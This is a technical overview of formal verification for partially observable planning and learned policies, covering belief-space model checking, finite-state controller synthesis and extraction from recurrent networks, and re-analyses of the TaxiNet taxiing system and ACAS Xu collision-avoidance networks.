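Planning tools from AI research mostly use discounted rewards, which give less weight to later events. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an event at step 100 counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its full value. Events far in the future hardly affect the result, so a tool can stop after finitely many steps and still bound its error.

Bork and colleagues call discounting inadequate for some safety analyses because it underestimates the probability of reaching a bad state after many steps. Suppose that one policy is certain to crash at step 100, while another crashes with probability 0.01 at the first step and never afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, their discounted risks are about 0.006 and 0.0095, so a planner that minimises discounted risk would choose the policy that always crashes.

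A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that discounted rewards cannot represent a safety objective exactly, but shows that they can approximate it to any accuracy. Its construction adds a final state that every unsafe state leads to, so a run can visit an unsafe state only once. With a factor of 0.9999, a crash at step 100 counts for 0.99 of its full value. But the planner then has to look much further ahead, and Junges and colleagues warn that factors close to 1 drastically reduce the size of the problems such methods can solve.

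### Exploring beliefs and cutting off the rest

Model checkers such as Storm bound the highest probability of reaching a target, without discounting, by building a finite part of the belief MDP.

1. Start from the initial belief and add the beliefs that can follow it, one for each combination of action and observation. Continue from the new beliefs.
2. Stop exploring at some beliefs, called cut-offs.
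3. Give each cut-off a value that stands in for the missing part. For an upper bound, use the belief-weighted average from the previous section, which assumes a fully informed policy from there on. For a lower bound, pick one policy that relies on observations and average its probabilities in the same way.
4. Run ordinary model checking on the finite MDP, once with the upper values and once with the lower ones.
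5. If the two results are too far apart, explore further from the cut-offs and repeat.

Suppose the target in the two-door game is to open the correct door, and the tool cuts off exploration after a single listen, at the beliefs 0.85 and 0.15. Opening the better door at once succeeds with probability 0.85, which gives the lower bound. A fully informed policy would succeed with probability 1, which gives the upper bound. If the tool explores until one side leads by two growls, the lower bound rises to 0.970, and with a lead of three it rises to 0.995.

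Cut-offs alone can leave the upper bound far too high, so Bork and colleagues combine them with a grid. At resolution 4, the grid contains only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/4. The tool replaces any other belief with a random choice among neighbouring grid beliefs, weighted so that they average to the original. For example, a belief of 0.85 becomes 0.75 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. This is like giving the agent extra information, which cannot lower the best achievable probability, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

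A finer grid gives a tighter bound but needs more memory. If 14 states look alike, there are 2,380 grid beliefs at resolution 4 and about 5.2 million at resolution 12. Storm saves memory by adding only grid beliefs that the exploration reaches. It also explores a belief further only if its bounds are still far apart and a nearly optimal policy from the previous round would reach it.

The bounds are sound, which means that they always hold if the model is correct. What they prove depends on whether the target is a failure that the tool maximises or minimises. With a limit of 1% on failures, there are four cases:

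| Quantity | Upper bound is at most 1% | Lower bound is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst policy | Every policy is safe enough | Some policy is too dangerous |
| Failure probability of the best policy | Some policy is safe enough | No policy is safe enough |

Only the top left case covers a neural policy that nobody has analysed. It holds for any network that receives no more than the modelled observations, however large its memory. The bottom left case shows that a good policy exists, and the tool can usually supply one, but it gives no guarantee about the policy an engineer has trained. The gap between the bounds may also never close. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the methods in Storm and PRISM, another widely used model checker, have no general guarantee of convergence.

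### Searching for small controllers

An engineer who needs only one good policy can skip the beliefs and search for a finite-state controller, a policy that has a finite set of memory states and updates its state after each observation. In the two-door game, three memory states are enough to wait for a lead of two growls, and five for a lead of three. Such a controller turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, so a model checker can compute the controller's failure probability exactly. Researchers also extract such controllers from neural networks to verify them.

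The number of candidate controllers grows quickly with the number of memory states, because each controller must fix an action and the next memory state for every combination of memory state and observation. With four actions and four observations, there are 256 controllers with one memory state, about 17 million with two and about 10²⁶ with five.

PAYNT, a tool described by Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, examines many controllers at once. It builds an MDP whose policies include every controller of a given size, as well as policies that switch between controllers during a run. The best policy in this MDP therefore does at least as well as any single controller. If that policy always makes the same choice for the same memory and observation, it is itself a controller and the search ends. Otherwise PAYNT refines the MDP.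 It also uses counterexamples to rule out groups of controllers without testing each one.

PAYNT proves that a good policy exists if its search finds one. A failed search does not rule out that a larger controller would succeed, so PAYNT cannot establish that every policy is safe. Belief exploration and controller search can support each other because Storm accepts cut-off values from outside. The tool SAYNT alternates between the two, using PAYNT's controllers to improve Storm's cut-off values and the policies Storm finds to guide PAYNT's search.

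### Results on benchmarks

Bork and colleagues measured how tight Storm's bounds are, limiting each run to one hour and 32 GB of memory. The table shows some of their results for the highest probability of reaching a target.

| Model | States | Fully informed policy | Bounds for policies that rely on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypt | about 70,000 | 1 | 0.2 (exact) |
| Grid with obstacles | 17 | 1 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
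| Drone avoiding a moving obstacle | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Refuelling robot, small | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 (exact) |
| Refuelling robot, medium | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Refuelling robot, large | 892 | 1 | 0.43 to 0.83 |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check. Crypt has a finite belief MDP, which Storm solved in 8.5 seconds. The medium refuelling model has less than a hundredth as many states, but its belief MDP is infinite, and Storm ran out of memory with a gap of 0.13 between the bounds. Tracking beliefs instead of states can be worth the effort, since it lowers the bound for Crypt from 1 to 0.2. But a gap of 0.13 or 0.40 is too wide to check a 1% limit.

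On ten models with infinite belief MDPs, Bork and colleagues also ran an earlier grid method in PRISM. At resolution 12, PRISM ran out of memory on nine of them and Storm on two. They attribute the difference mostly to Storm building the grid as it explores, and partly to engineering effort.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report on a 2023 comparison of verification tools run under the same time and memory limits. They tested each POMDP tool on a different benchmark with default settings, so the results show where each tool performed poorly but cannot be used to rank the tools.

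| Tool | Benchmark | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Grid of length 4 | Ran out of time or memory above resolution 11 |
| Storm | Refuelling robot, length 10 | Ran out of memory above resolution 5 |
| PAYNT | Grid with obstacles, length 4 | Ran out of time above controller size 5 |

PAYNT's controllers improved greatly with a little memory but only slightly with more, while run times rose steeply. Useful controllers may therefore be small, at least on this grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models as "in its infancy".

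In practice, checking a POMDP still takes more work than checking an MDP. In Volk and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, a single standard command checks an MDP, but Storm's Python interface has no such command for POMDPs, so the user has to start a belief exploration, choose its options and read the resulting interval. For the fruit game with theft, the bounds still matched, but the POMDP took significantly longer to check than the MDP.

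All these results concern models that researchers wrote by hand, mostly grid worlds and small protocols, with every transition and observation probability given and assumed correct. For a robot with a camera, someone would first have to estimate the perception model, and the benchmarks do not test that step. Even small models written by experts can be wrong. Bork and colleagues had to change Crypt and a maze model because the originals contained a modelling error, which matching bounds would not have revealed.

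## Verifying learned policies that have memory

An agent that can't observe the full state usually needs memory to act well, and a learned policy usually gets it from a recurrent neural network. Such a network is hard to verify because its memory can take infinitely many values. The usual remedy is to copy its behaviour into a finite-state controller and verify that instead. Verifying the controller gives an exact failure probability for the controller, but not for the network.

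### Why recurrent networks are hard to check

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its memory vector, and updates it after every observation. In the simplest design the new vector is

hₜ = σ(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the latest observation, W, U and b are learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The network then computes its action from hₜ. (Machine-learning papers call hₜ the "hidden state", which has nothing to do with the hidden state of an environment.)

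A model checker verifies a memoryless policy by querying the network once for each state. With a recurrent network, the action also depends on the memory vector, so the checker has to track pairs of a state and a memory vector. Different histories usually produce different vectors, even when the policy should behave the same way after each. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps, and without a limit on the number of steps, the checker may never run out of new pairs.

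Engineers can instead analyse the weights. One way is to fix a number of steps and connect one copy of the network per step, which produces a larger network without memory. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the computation this takes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Other tools track a range for each number in the memory vector. These ranges allow combinations of values that no history produces, so the tools can report failures that could never happen.

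Marzari and Marchesini also tested when exact calculation becomes too slow. They trained recurrent policies to navigate small grids and adapted an existing tool to compute what fraction of the possible memory vectors leads to a collision. The computation took about 4 minutes for a memory of 4 numbers and 18 minutes for 8. For 12 numbers, on a larger grid, the tool did not finish within the 45-minute limit.

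Most mature tools avoid the problem by checking one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). A typical property they check is that the policy never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly off. The survey warns that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors add up.

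### From a network to a Markov chain

The approach through controllers goes back to 2019, when Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined training and model checking in a loop:

1. Train a recurrent network to choose actions from observations.
2. Extract a finite-state controller that imitates it.
3. Combine the controller with the POMDP into a Markov chain.
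4. Compute the failure probability of this chain exactly.
5. If it is too high, find the situations responsible, improve the policy there and repeat.

The chain in step 3 is called the product. Each of its states is a pair (s, n), where s is the state of the environment and n is the controller's memory state. If s produces the observation z, the next pair is (s′, n′) with probability

η(n′ | n, z) · Σ δ(a | n, z) · T(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a.

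Here δ gives the controller's action probabilities and η the probabilities of its next memory state. The formula assumes that each environment state produces one fixed observation, but it also covers noisy sensors if the state includes the latest reading. The pair of environment state and memory state contains everything that affects the next step, so the Markov property holds again. With |S| environment states and |N| memory states, the chain has at most |S| × |N| states.

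Take the controller from the previous section that waits for a lead of two growls in the two-door game. Its three memory states record whether the left leads by one, the right leads by one, or neither leads. Write f₁, f₀ and f₋₁ for the probability of opening the tiger's door when the tiger's true side leads by one, when neither side leads, and when the wrong side leads by one. Each growl comes from the true side with probability 0.85, so

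f₀ = 0.85 f₁ + 0.15 f₋₁,  f₁ = 0.15 f₀,  f₋₁ = 0.85 f₀ + 0.15.

The solution is f₀ ≈ 0.030, which matches the earlier result from Bayes' rule. The calculation didn't require beliefs because the controller's memory reduces all possible histories to three cases.

### How Carr and colleagues extract and improve controllers

Carr and colleagues generated training data by computing a good policy for an agent that knows the state, simulating it, and recording only the observations and actions. They trained the network to predict the actions from the observations. In 2019 they wrote the controller's memory rule by hand, for example "go to the next memory state when an observation repeats", and took only the action probabilities from the network.

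In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) automate the memory rule. They pass the memory vector through a small layer that rounds each output to −1, 0 or 1, so three outputs allow at most 27 memory states. They then run the modified network in simulation and record which memory state follows which.

If the controller fails its specification, the model checker identifies the pairs of state and memory from which the risk is too high. Nearly equal action probabilities in these pairs suggest that the network has had too little training there, so the method generates new training runs that start from them. If one action is clearly more probable and the controller still fails, the method gives the controller more memory.

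Carr and colleagues tested this on grids where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. The robot observes only nearby cells. They compared the controllers with an extension of PRISM for POMDPs, under limits of 12 GB of memory and about 28 hours.

| Grid | States | Success probability, PRISM | Success probability, extracted controller | Time for the controller |
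|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 minutes |
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3 minutes |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | Out of memory | 0.95 | 5 minutes |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | Out of memory | 0.85 | 43 minutes |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | Out of memory | 0.98 | 2.3 hours |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | Out of memory | 0.97 | 17 hours |
| 40 × 40 | – | Out of memory | Out of time | – |

For grids of 20 × 20 and above, the training data came from a 10 × 10 grid, but the model checker still had to analyse the full model. The probabilities are exact but low for a safety case. Even the best controller in the table fails 2% of the time, twice what a 1% limit allows. PRISM gave no result to compare against on the larger grids, so it is unclear whether a better policy exists.

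The method did worse on a task in which a rover decides which rocks to drill and can first check whether a rock is valuable. A policy that knows the state has no reason to check, so the training data contained no checks. Carr and colleagues had to make the rover check nearby rocks occasionally. Even then, on a version with 801 states, the extracted controller earned 15.00, compared with 19.23 for a conventional POMDP solver. Imitating a fully informed policy can therefore leave out actions that an agent needs when part of the state is hidden.

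### Which policy the guarantee covers

Carr and colleagues state in both papers that the guarantees do not directly carry over to the network. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* goes further, saying that extraction from recurrent networks provides no formal guarantees. This is true only of the network. The model checker computes the controller's failure probability exactly, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller.

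The controller's guarantee would hold approximately for the network if the two never differed much. If the probabilities they assign to any set of actions differ by at most ε after every possible history, their failure probabilities over 20 steps differ by at most 20ε. If the controller's failure probability is 0.005, ε must be at most 0.00025 to guarantee that the network's is at most 0.01. Extraction does not establish any such bound because it matches the two only on sampled runs, and the network might act completely differently after a history missing from the sample.

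Marzari and Marchesini test the network itself with a statistical method. It draws random memory vectors, uses a trained classifier to discard those that could not arise in a given situation, and counts how often the rest lead to a forbidden action. On a 4 × 4 grid, it estimated this rate at 1.42%, with a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, while the exact tool gave 1.44%. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the sampled vectors could never occur.

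The result is hard to compare with a failure probability because it gives equal weight to all memory vectors the classifier accepts, however rarely they occur, and concerns single decisions in chosen situations. On the 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, which is too wide to check a 1% limit. The margin also depends on how well the classifier's training data cover the vectors that can arise.

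### Lexpop: larger models, smaller controllers

Carr and colleagues trained their networks by imitation. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Lexpop, which uses reinforcement learning instead. The network trains in a fast simulator built from the POMDP, so it can learn to gather information if doing so increases its reward.

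Lexpop then records about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and extracts a controller in one of two ways. An older algorithm, Alergia, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches if the network behaves in statistically similar ways after them. Hudák and colleagues' own method trains a second network to imitate the first, but limits its memory to a fixed number of states. The user sets this number, whereas the number of states Alergia produces depends on the data. Storm then computes the controller's value on the full POMDP.

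This last step also keeps training adjustments out of the final figure. Hudák and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.995 and added artificial rewards for reaching the goal, but Storm evaluates the controller on the original, undiscounted specification.

They compared Lexpop with SAYNT, the tool that alternates between exploring beliefs and searching for controllers. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model, and Lexpop took about as long. Lexpop's results in the table are for controllers with three memory states, averaged over ten runs after leaving out the best and worst quarters. The values are rewards for the first three models and probabilities of reaching a target for the last three, and higher is better for both.

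| Model | States | SAYNT | Lexpop's network (simulated) | Lexpop's controller (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rock sampling | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Communication network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Interception | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evasion | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Lexpop clearly lost to SAYNT on rock sampling, and the difference on the maze was not statistically significant. Lexpop won on the larger models, where SAYNT had too many beliefs and controllers to search and hardly improved on its initial memoryless policy. An extension of Lexpop to several candidate POMDPs lost to an earlier tool on the two models with fewer than 400 states and won on most of the larger ones. Hudák and colleagues could not get the 2021 method of Carr and colleagues to run, so there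 is no direct comparison between that method and Lexpop.

### Learning a controller from questions

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, from May 2026, describes CPLUS, a method that needs no neural network. It adapts L*, a 1987 algorithm that reconstructs a finite automaton using two kinds of query: what the automaton outputs after a given input, and whether a proposed reconstruction is correct. In CPLUS, a planner answers the first kind by sampling possible futures and recommending an action after a given history. For the second kind, Storm checks whether the proposed controller meets the specification.

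The paper illustrates this with a robot on a grid four cells wide. The robot starts at the left edge and observes only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The probability that the robot never leaves the grid or enters certain cells must be above 0.7.

The planner first recommends going right, so CPLUS proposes a controller that always goes right. Storm rejects it because four successful moves, which have probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, take the robot off the grid. CPLUS then queries the planner along this failing run and finds that it recommends going up after three moves. The histories before and after this point therefore need different memory states. The next proposed controller has four memory states and moves the robot right three times, then back and forth between two safe cells. The three moves right all succeed with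 probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so Storm accepts the controller.

Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct for the model, because Storm has checked it. But CPLUS can return one only if the policy implied by the planner's answers is regular, meaning that some finite-state controller would give the same answers after every history. For example, suppose an agent in the two-door game must listen until a bell rings at a random time and then open the door with fewer growls. This policy isn't regular, because the difference between the two doors' growl counts can grow without limit, and a finite memory can only count so far.

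The paper proves a relative completeness result for CPLUS, which will finish with a correct controller if the planner's policy is regular and exceeds the required safety probability by some margin, and if the planner's discount factor is close enough to 1. As with the undecidable problems in the previous section, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a suitable controller exists. Considering only finite controllers does not rule out a solution, because the paper also proves that if any policy stays safe forever with a probability above the threshold, some finite-state controller does too. But the planner may not follow such a policy, and the experiments used its default discount factor of 0.95 without checking that this was high enough.

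The test models had at most a few hundred states, and each tool had about ten minutes. CPLUS did best relative to PAYNT on tasks that needed a lot of memory. In a corridor where the robot must go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none. Storm's belief exploration solved the same task in a second. On five random 20 × 20 grids with a required safety probability of only 0.5, PAYNT succeeded on four and CPLUS on none.

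On every model where CPLUS met the threshold, Storm or PAYNT met it too, but CPLUS sometimes produced a more compact policy. For a card game with 197 states, Storm explored 2,526 beliefs. CPLUS, using Storm's policy in place of the planner, produced a controller with 108 memory states.

### Lost precision, real sensors and the known model

The performance lost in extraction is usually small compared with the differences between tools, but it can still exceed a safety limit. On the drone model, the success probability fell from 0.61 for the network to 0.58 for the controller, a drop three times the size of a 1% limit on failures. In one of the experiments with several candidate POMDPs, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network keep a continuous memory, it matched the original, so the restriction to a few memory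 states had caused the loss. More memory states would reduce the loss but make the Markov chain larger.

Real sensor data are a bigger obstacle. A controller needs an entry for every combination of memory state and observation. The grids of Carr and colleagues had 256 possible observations, and Lexpop's tests had at most about 158,000. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. An engineer would first have to use a separate network to reduce images to a few labels, and then estimate that network's perception model.

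The number of states also grows quickly. Two robots on a 100 × 100 grid, each with eight possible headings, have 80,000² = 6.4 billion joint states, more than 12,000 times as many as Lexpop's drone model.

All three methods also need a complete and correct POMDP. A network can learn by trial and error without one, but the product Markov chain is built from the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities. In Lexpop, the training simulator comes from the same model, so an error in the model affects both the policy and the check. If the microphone in the two-door game is right 75% of the time instead of the modeled 85%, the controller with three memory states opens the tiger's door with probability 0.1, but the model checker would still report 0.030.

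## Two aircraft systems re-examined: runway guidance and collision avoidance

An aircraft camera's error rates vary with the light and the markings in view, whereas the microphone in the two-door game has a single error rate. A first analysis of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, used one set of error rates for all conditions. A later team used separate rates for bright and dark images. It computed a failure probability of 0.307 with the single set, 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Re-analysis also found that the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, steered aircraft into collisions even with perfect information, so hidden state did not cause those failures.

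### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

TaxiNet uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the centreline and the aircraft's heading. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, a team that included Boeing engineers, call TaxiNet a simple prototype "not intended for deployment".

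The researchers ran the system about 4,000 times in a flight simulator, with random daytime hours, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimate, the aircraft always met the requirement. The steering rule was therefore good enough for those runs, and the network's errors had caused the failures.

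Many of these errors came from lasting conditions. The system did badly in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, but not when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered off the runway near an intersection with another runway. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82–86%, but at the intersection the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

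### A table in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues used model checking to compute the probability of a failure. A camera can produce too many different images to check one by one, so they removed the images from the model.

They divided the distance from the centreline into five classes and the heading into three. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions, and the researchers counted how often the network reported each class for each true class. The resulting table of counts is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives a perception model. This is the part for the heading:

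| True heading | Images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Combining the table with the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves gives a Markov chain. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

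One path to failure takes only two steps, starting with the aircraft in the centre and heading straight. The network reports "centre" with probability 0.842 and "left" with probability 0.304. The model treats these reports as independent, so the probability of both is 0.26. The controller responds by steering right, which leaves the aircraft right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the network again reports "centre" and "left" with probability 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.04. If it does, the controller steers right again and the heading passes 35 degrees. In the chain, this path has a probability of 0.26 × 0.04, or about 0.01.

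That multiplication is valid only if the second error is independent of the first, given the aircraft's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues state a similar assumption: the distribution of the network's inputs "remains fixed over time", and the images are "independently drawn samples from this fixed underlying distribution". The chain also draws a new image at every step, so in the model a misleading shadow in one image does not make a shadow in the next more likely.

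They also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but their tool could handle at most four steps within two hours.

### Ten checks in the same light

The independence assumption has an especially large effect on a guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to the system. They searched the network for patterns of neuron activity that had accompanied wrong estimates. If a new image produces such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another, and after ten failures in a row it enters a fail-safe state. Of the 11,108 images, 17.9% failed the check. Heading accuracy was 76% on the 9,125 that passed, compared with 70% on all of them.

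In the model, each repeat is independent, so the probability that all ten fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not calculate the opposite extreme, in which every failure comes from a condition, such as low sun, that lasts through all ten readings. In that case, all ten readings fail whenever one does, so the probability is 0.179, about five million times as high. The true value for a real camera probably lies somewhere in between, but a confusion matrix can't show where because it doesn't record the order of the images.

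Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the probability of giving up is very small and take this as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. If a condition persists, however, the aircraft might stop on many of its trips. That would be a nuisance rather than an accident if stopping is safe. Wrong estimates that pass the check are a more serious problem, because the failure probabilities for the guarded system are also calculated on the assumption that these errors are independent from step to step.

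### Bright and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 analysis, split Boeing's images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

The errors in the dark also tend in one direction. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network classified 499 dark images correctly and misclassified 621 as "centre, left", compared with 964 and 44 for bright images. The controller steers right whenever it receives "centre, left", so in the dark it often steers a correctly aligned aircraft off the centreline.

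Watson and colleagues built one Markov chain for bright conditions, one for dark, and a pooled chain for comparison, in which the lighting is redrawn at every step in proportion to the number of bright and dark images. They computed the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each. The nominal start requires the aircraft to be in the centre and heading straight with probability at least 0.9, and assigns the remaining probability to the states that make an error most likely. The other start applies the same rule to an aircraft on the far right.

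| Lighting in the two stretches | Nominal start | Start on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The pooled figure for a nominal start is ten times the bright figure and just over half the dark one. It applies to an aircraft whose surroundings can switch between day and night from one step to the next. The two accuracies and the overall accuracy of 70% imply that about 57% of the images are dark. The probability of ten dark steps in a row is therefore only about 0.004 in the pooled chain, although every step is dark on a real night.

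The pooled figure is roughly right as an average over many runs. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright, the average would be at most 0.33. But the 57% is a share of Boeing's images, which is little evidence of when aircraft taxi. For an operator who taxis only at night, the figure for dark runs would apply, as in the earlier example of a fleet with a bad mode.

Splitting the data changed only the estimate. The aircraft has the same network and controller in both chains, and the controller receives no information about the lighting. An operator could use the result by allowing the system to steer only in bright conditions. Even then, 0.030 is three times a 1% limit, and the table shows that it depends on a good starting position.

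### A bound for any sequence of conditions

An operator often can't predict when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers every order of bright and dark stretches. It requires a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's positions, here called φ, with two properties:

1. If φ holds at the start of a stretch, the probability of an error during that stretch is at most ε, whether it is bright or dark.
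2. If no error occurs, φ holds again at the end of the stretch.

The probability of an error over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet, the researchers found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five. (The two-stretch bound can be below the 0.551 in the table because some nominal starts violate φ.) For bright stretches alone, they found a φ with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.18 for 20 stretches.

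Unlike the pooled figure, this bound holds for an operator who works only at night. It doesn't require an estimate of how often it is dark or how lighting changes over time. However, it soon becomes too high to be useful because it allows for the worst possible order of light and dark conditions.

The rule still assumes that the list of conditions is complete, that each condition has representative images, and that the lighting changes only between stretches. It also assumes that, within a condition, the network's report depends only on the aircraft's current position class. Watson and colleagues say this last assumption may cause inaccuracy, and they leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work. They also say that error probabilities from such simplified models "should be taken with a grain of salt".

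Other simulator tests suggest that brightness alone does not determine the error rate. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed the starting positions from which a version of TaxiNet would leave the runway. From one position, 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning. At night the aircraft stayed on the runway because the marking was too dim to cause this error. From another position, at 190 metres, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the network could not make out the centreline.

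The marking remains in view for several steps, so the errors it causes are not independent even in constant light. A model could account for the marking by adding the distance along the runway to the state. To account for the shadows Fremont and colleagues described, it would also need the time of day and the cloud cover. Each added variable requires more images, and the modeler must first think to include it. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find the failure at the marking once.

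Later work has improved other parts of the method. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each estimated error rate with a pessimistic one from a confidence interval. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges of error rates, then uses data from a new environment to calculate the probability that the true rates there lie within those ranges. This can show that a bright-light model does not fit the dark. But its model also draws the conditions afresh at every step, so it too leaves out conditions that persist from one step to the next.

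### ACAS Xu: from one advisory to a whole encounter

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft turn advisories to keep it away from another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP and computed a large table of scores for the possible advisories. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the table was too big for existing avionics and describes how neural networks can approximate it. In simulated encounters the networks performed as well as the table.

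There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It then selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

Most verification of these networks checks open-loop properties, which constrain a network's output for a given set of inputs. For example, the system must advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still used ten of these properties as a benchmark, with 186 separate checks.

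A closed-loop property concerns the whole encounter, for example that the two aircraft never collide. To check it, an analyst has to follow how each turn changes the aircraft's positions and how each new set of positions changes the next advisory. A network can advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and still advise it too late, or advise turning back too soon.

### Searching backwards from a collision

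Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for all the speeds and angles the networks were meant to handle. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude.

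Distances, speeds and angles vary continuously, so Bak and Tran rounded them to a grid before passing them to the networks. This is what they call quantising the state. The search then runs backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep those in which the system would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
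4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.
5. Replay that path without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and search again.

Starting from the collisions saves work because the search ignores the many encounters that end safely. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

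It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. They describe four in detail:

| Speed of own aircraft (feet per second) | Speed of intruder (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path |
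| 964 | 1,198 | With the aircraft also converging in altitude, the system kept advising right turns until the collision |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling, because the aircraft would not have collided without the system. In the fourth case, the advisory switched just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause.

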